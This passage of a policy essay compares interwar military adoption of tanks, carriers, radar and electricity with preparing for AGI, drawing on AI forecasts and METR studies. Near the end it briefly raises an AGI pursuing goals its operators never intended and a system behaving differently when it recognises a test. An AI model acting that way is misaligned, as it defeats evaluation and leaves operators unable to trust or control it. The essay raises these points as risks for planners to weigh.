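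Such exercises are more useful when they pose a specific question. In testimony published as *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre of RAND asked senators what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers. Officials could plan for that by deciding whose software to repair first and who should have access to the model, without agreeing on whether it counted as AGI.

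### Scientists and planners

The Tizard Committee helped the RAF because its scientists could recommend tactics and work with officers on repeated trials. Project Agincourt, the team preparing the new command, has a somewhat similar aim. It plans to connect drone operators with engineers and entrepreneurs, and to move decisions and money closer to frontline units. Its leaders are Owen West, a former Marine and energy trader who directed the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who has developed unmanned systems. Their experience is useful for buying and using drones, but it is not the same as having AI researchers help plan operations.

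Hegseth also announced Project Meridian, which will study future warfare. According to Vincent, its co-directors are Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Palmer Luckey of the weapons company Anduril, and Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House. The Pentagon could learn from Musk's and Luckey's technical staff, and the Bureau of Aeronautics also worked closely with manufacturers. But their companies could profit from the project's advice, so people without a financial stake should run any trials that follow.

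Danzig complained in 2025 that the government had far too little AI expertise at senior levels and was too distant from the leading companies. A Senate bill of October 2026 would address part of this by creating reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Reports would give officials more information about the models they use, but would not bring scientists into planning with officers.

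### Which arrangements concern AGI

Government terminology makes this harder to judge, because an official document about "super intelligence" may concern ordinary software. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition.

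| Arrangement | What it covers | Connection to AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Warfare Command | Drones and other unmanned systems | Little; its approved mission is unmanned warfare |
| Responsible AI office | Oversight of military AI in general | Indirect, through testing skills |
| June 2026 order | Access to leading models before release | Closest of the government measures |
| October 2026 Senate bill | Large AI contractors | Partial, since it covers the most advanced commercial models |
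| Project Meridian | Future warfare and technology | Possible, but AGI is not its stated purpose |
| Day After AGI exercises | Decisions by senior officials | Direct, but run by a research organization |

Drones are thus where the Pentagon has gone furthest in copying the interwar successes, and it already has evidence about them from a major war. A new drone command is not evidence that the Pentagon is ready for AGI.

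### China

Much less public evidence is available about China's arrangements. Daniels wrote in 2023 that China, like the United States, had created new organizations to bring AI into its armed forces. He thought rivalry between branches, inexperience and the leadership's desire for central control could affect their progress. Horowitz, by contrast, feared that China might adopt AI faster than the United States. Both views are plausible, but neither man offers detailed evidence from Chinese units. Observers between the wars underrated some rivals and overrated others, so the Pentagon should not base its own pace of adoption on either guess.

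## Where the comparison with AGI breaks down

The interwar record is a good guide to AGI only if armed forces would adopt AGI much as they adopted tanks, carriers and radar. AGI differs most from those technologies in whether it exists yet, who builds it, how quickly it changes, and whether it can act without people. Some of these differences matter less than they seem, because the interwar services faced milder versions of the same problems.

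### Existing machines and future capabilities

Officers who doubted the tank in 1927 were arguing about how to use a machine that existed, and they could go to Salisbury Plain and watch 45 tanks. Many AGI skeptics doubt that anyone will build AGI soon, and an army cannot settle that question by holding an exercise.

But interwar officers also had to judge machines that did not exist yet. The *Proceedings* skeptic of 1925 was mostly right about the aircraft of his day but wrong about later ones. The Air Ministry funded radar research before anyone in Britain had built a set, but it could rely on Arnold Wilkins's calculation, and physicists understood radio waves well by 1935. There is no equivalent calculation for AGI, because nobody has a theory that reliably predicts what a more powerful AI model will be able to do.

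The AI of 2026 is also real. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, using the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Dan Williams (2026) sympathizes with skeptics but finds that their best arguments concern speed and scale. They expect AI to improve itself more slowly, and to change the world more gradually, than enthusiasts do. Few of them dispute the direction. Similarly, most admirals in the 1930s agreed that aircraft would become more important, even as they disagreed about carriers.

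It may also be hard to tell when AGI has arrived. Horowitz told ChinaTalk that people tend to call an ability "programming" once a machine has it, so they could still be arguing about AGI in 15 years.

### How much weight military skepticism deserves

People often cite the officers who laughed at tanks as a reason to ignore doubts about AGI. Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on a probability, shows why this is a weak argument. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose 30 percent of new military technologies succeed, and the services are skeptical of 70 percent of those that succeed and 80 percent of those that fail. The chance that a technology will succeed, given that the services doubt it, is

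(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.21 / 0.77 ≈ 27%

The services doubt most technologies, so their skepticism lowers the probability that a technology will succeed only from 30 to 27 percent. Out of 100 technologies, they doubt 21 of the 30 that succeed and 56 of the 70 that fail. A historian who studies only successes will find the 21 and miss the 56. Skepticism from such services is therefore a poor reason to dismiss AGI, but it isn't a reason to believe in AGI either.

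A service's opinion is much more informative when it comes from running good trials. The second row of the table is based on the assumption that a service running such trials doubts only 20 percent of the technologies that succeed.

| Service | Doubts successes | Doubts failures | Chance of success if it is skeptical | Chance of success if it is supportive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts most new technology | 70% | 80% | 27% | 39% |
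| Judges by good trials | 20% | 80% | 10% | 63% |

For AI, we already have some evidence about which forecasters to trust. Williams reports that in a 2022 tournament, a group of "superforecasters" (people with excellent forecasting records) gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did so in July 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts covering 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected in six months usually took six to 18.

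Some enthusiasts were also too optimistic. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of rapid AI progress and found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. These records are a good reason to give less weight to general skepticism about AI capabilities, but they are much weaker evidence about how useful AI will be in war.

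### Private companies and restricted evidence

Interwar governments ordered tanks and carriers, set the requirements and saw the trial results. Private companies now lead AI development, and Daniels notes that the military is not at the cutting edge.

As a result, outsiders may be unable to check the most important evidence. In fall 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions, but defense officials who read them cannot check much of the reasoning.

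Interwar armed services also relied on private companies. GEMA built radar for the German navy, and Vickers sold tankettes to many countries, but their military customers could insist on a trial before buying more. The Royal Navy's dependence on the RAF for aircraft is a closer parallel to a defense ministry's dependence on AI companies, but the navy eventually regained control of its aviation. A ministry would find it much harder to take control of the AI industry, so it has to negotiate access and employ people who can test what it gets.

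### Two decades or two years

The US Navy had almost twenty years between commissioning *Langley* and fighting with carriers. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think AGI may leave much less time (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). In November, they all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The term roughly means AI good enough that a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

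Their main evidence was METR's study. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on a combined benchmark had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the period before. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

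METR also measures the length of the tasks AI can complete, judged by how long they take skilled people. Williams reports that for certain software tasks, the task length at which AI succeeds half the time has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under different assumptions. The task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, but if they double every four months, that error equals only about five months of progress.

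In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI that excels at AI research may not excel in other fields, because data is harder to collect there. Jon Lindsay's argument about scarce and falsified data suggests that war is one such field. Tadepalli adds that Anthropic may also have given its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration.

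Tadepalli also doubts the claims by Anthropic's staff, made in informal polls, that AI made them up to 12 times faster. Even a sevenfold gain would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best AI models, which Tadepalli finds hard to believe. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up for the newest models, their answers implied a gain of only about 1.3 times. However, OpenAI asked them to compare the newest models with an older one, GPT-5.2, so the answers exclude any gain from GPT-5.2 itself.

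AI's performance on real work also lags behind its performance on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time inside two companies with estimates extrapolated from benchmarks. The estimates were 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. If task lengths double every four months, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months. But Naam finds the gap is growing, so the delay could be longer.

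AI also performs unevenly across kinds of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts its agents' success rate in October at 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent at writing code that serves models to users. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful. The judgment needed to design such tests is closer to a staff officer's work than most coding is.

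Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasizes that METR's study found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. This is a good reason to doubt that progress will soon halt, but it does not establish a date. Forecasts are also unstable. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The evidence for rapid progress is strong, but a ministry should not build its plans around any single year.

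Rapid progress also makes trial results go out of date. Over a two-year trial, the length of task AI can complete would grow 64-fold if it doubled every four months, and about 11-fold if it doubled every seven. By the end, officers would know a lot about a model that was too outdated to buy. Shorter, repeated trials would help. Radar is a better guide here than carriers, because the British government paid for it in stages.

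### Faster research and independent action

A tank could not help design the next tank, but AGI could speed up research, including research on AI, which might make falling behind more dangerous. Suppose a leading country's yearly progress doubles, from one unit in the first year to two in the second and four in the third, and a rival follows the same path a year later. After three years the leader has seven units and the rival has three. After four years they have 15 and seven. The rival is still a year behind, but the gap has grown from four units to eight. If both countries had made steady progress of one unit a year, the gap would have stayed at one unit.

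So far, however, followers have often caught up quickly. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, argues that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, showed that a rival can follow within about three months by training on a leader's outputs. Tadepalli adds that Google's public models caught up with OpenAI's and Anthropic's in 2026, although many observers had thought Google could no longer compete. These cases are evidence against a permanent lead, though companies may have stronger unreleased models.

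AGI could also act on its own, and this objection to the comparison is harder to answer. An interwar service that bought the wrong weapon wasted money and perhaps lost battles. An AGI might pursue goals its operators never intended, so adopting it too early could also create a new danger. Lifland and colleagues think AI companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher reliably follow human intentions. Trials may also be less informative, because a system that recognizes a test may behave differently outside it.

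Armed forces already command people who act independently and sometimes disobey, as Guderian did after crossing the Meuse. But his superiors had known him for years and could remove him from command, as they briefly did. Officers have no comparable experience with AGI, and the history of tanks, carriers and radar offers little help in dealing with an AGI that disobeys.

### Electricity as a better comparison

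Ding and Dafoe argue in *Engines of power* that carriers are the wrong model for AI because they consider AI a general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving, has many uses and depends on improvements in related technologies. Daniels also questions the carrier analogy, since AI has no single platform and spans every military service.

Ding and Dafoe argue that a general-purpose technology changes armed forces through many separate applications and by making industry more productive, and that both effects take a long time. They test this on electricity. Around 1900 many people expected electric rays that would destroy armies, but electricity mainly brought searchlights, radio, telephones and better control of guns. It also made mass production easier, which helped American factories build more than 250,000 planes in the Second World War.

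The table uses Ding and Dafoe's dates for some of these applications.

| Application | Introduced | Widely adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Radio in the British navy | 1900 | 1914 |
| Radio in military aircraft | 1916–18 | 1938, in Germany |
| Electric firing of British naval guns | Early 1870s | 1914, in half the battle fleet |
| Electrically powered American machine guns | 1950s | 1960s |

Part of the delay came from people rather than equipment. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers thought it threatened their authority aboard ship. The US Army also struggled to keep its electricians, who earned about $40 a month while civilians with similar skills earned about $100. The Army at first preferred direct current for its coastal forts but switched to alternating current because civilian industry had done so.

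Ding and Dafoe then compare Britain and Russia. Russia's army and navy sponsored electrical research and had excellent electric mines, but the country's electrical industry was weak. Russia did not match Britain's 1910 electricity output per person until 1930. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones, and the Germans could read Russian marching orders. The Germans captured about 100,000 men.

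Russia might have lagged simply because it was poor or badly organized, so Ding and Dafoe also examine its submarines, which were specialized weapons with few other uses. Russia did much better with them. It had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war and launched the first submarine minelayer in 1912. In the Baltic, one class of Russian submarine sank eight merchant ships in 1916–17, while British submarines there sank 15 in all. Ding and Dafoe conclude that a broad industrial base matters more for general-purpose technologies than for specialized weapons. They therefore doubt that AI will quickly narrow the gap between strong and weak armed forces.

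Submarines are an imperfect check in this comparison. The number of ships sunk depends on how many targets pass by, and Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that Russia relied on Germany for submarine engines. Radar also complicates the argument. Japan's small electronics industry held back its radar, as Ding and Dafoe would expect. But a good industrial base evidently wasn't enough for Germany, which had a strong electrical industry and excellent radar sets and still took until 1944 to unify its air defenses.

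Ding and Dafoe suggest that if AI follows electricity's timetable, its long period of development, counted from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, could last until around the 2050s. That estimate is much less convincing than their account of how electricity spread. They note that some AI systems, unlike electricity, can act autonomously, and that there is some evidence that newer general-purpose technologies have paid off faster. Electrification was delayed while people redesigned factories and trained electricians. AGI could do some of the comparable work itself by writing software, planning a reorganization and teaching people to use it. It would still need new equipment, and commanders might resist it as naval officers resisted radio.

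Individual applications can also mature much faster than the technology as a whole. Ding and Dafoe date radar to the 1940s, but Chain Home was working in 1939, less than five years after the Daventry test. A defense ministry could therefore face urgent decisions about a few uses of AGI, such as finding flaws in software, decades before AGI had its wider effects.

### Which interwar inferences survive

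The case for cheap trials before large commitments still holds despite all these objections, if the trials are short and the ministry has access to the models. If electricity is the better comparison, sharing results becomes more important, because logistics officers, codebreakers and pilots would each discover different uses for AGI, and some would repeat one another's mistakes. The distinction between owning a technology and using it well also still holds, since both German radar and Russian electric mines illustrate it.

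It is much less safe to infer that a service can wait for a new generation of specialists to reach high rank. Even if the slower forecasts are roughly right, a lieutenant who specializes in AI today will not become an admiral before AGI arrives. The US Navy's ability to learn after the war began is also a doubtful precedent, because a rival's AI might improve greatly during a single campaign. An internal sponsor like Moffett is also unlikely to control how the technology develops, because companies own the most capable models.

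The interwar record cannot support any estimate of when AGI will arrive. It is also a poor guide to controlling a system that might act against its operators' wishes, because the machines of that period had no goals of their own.
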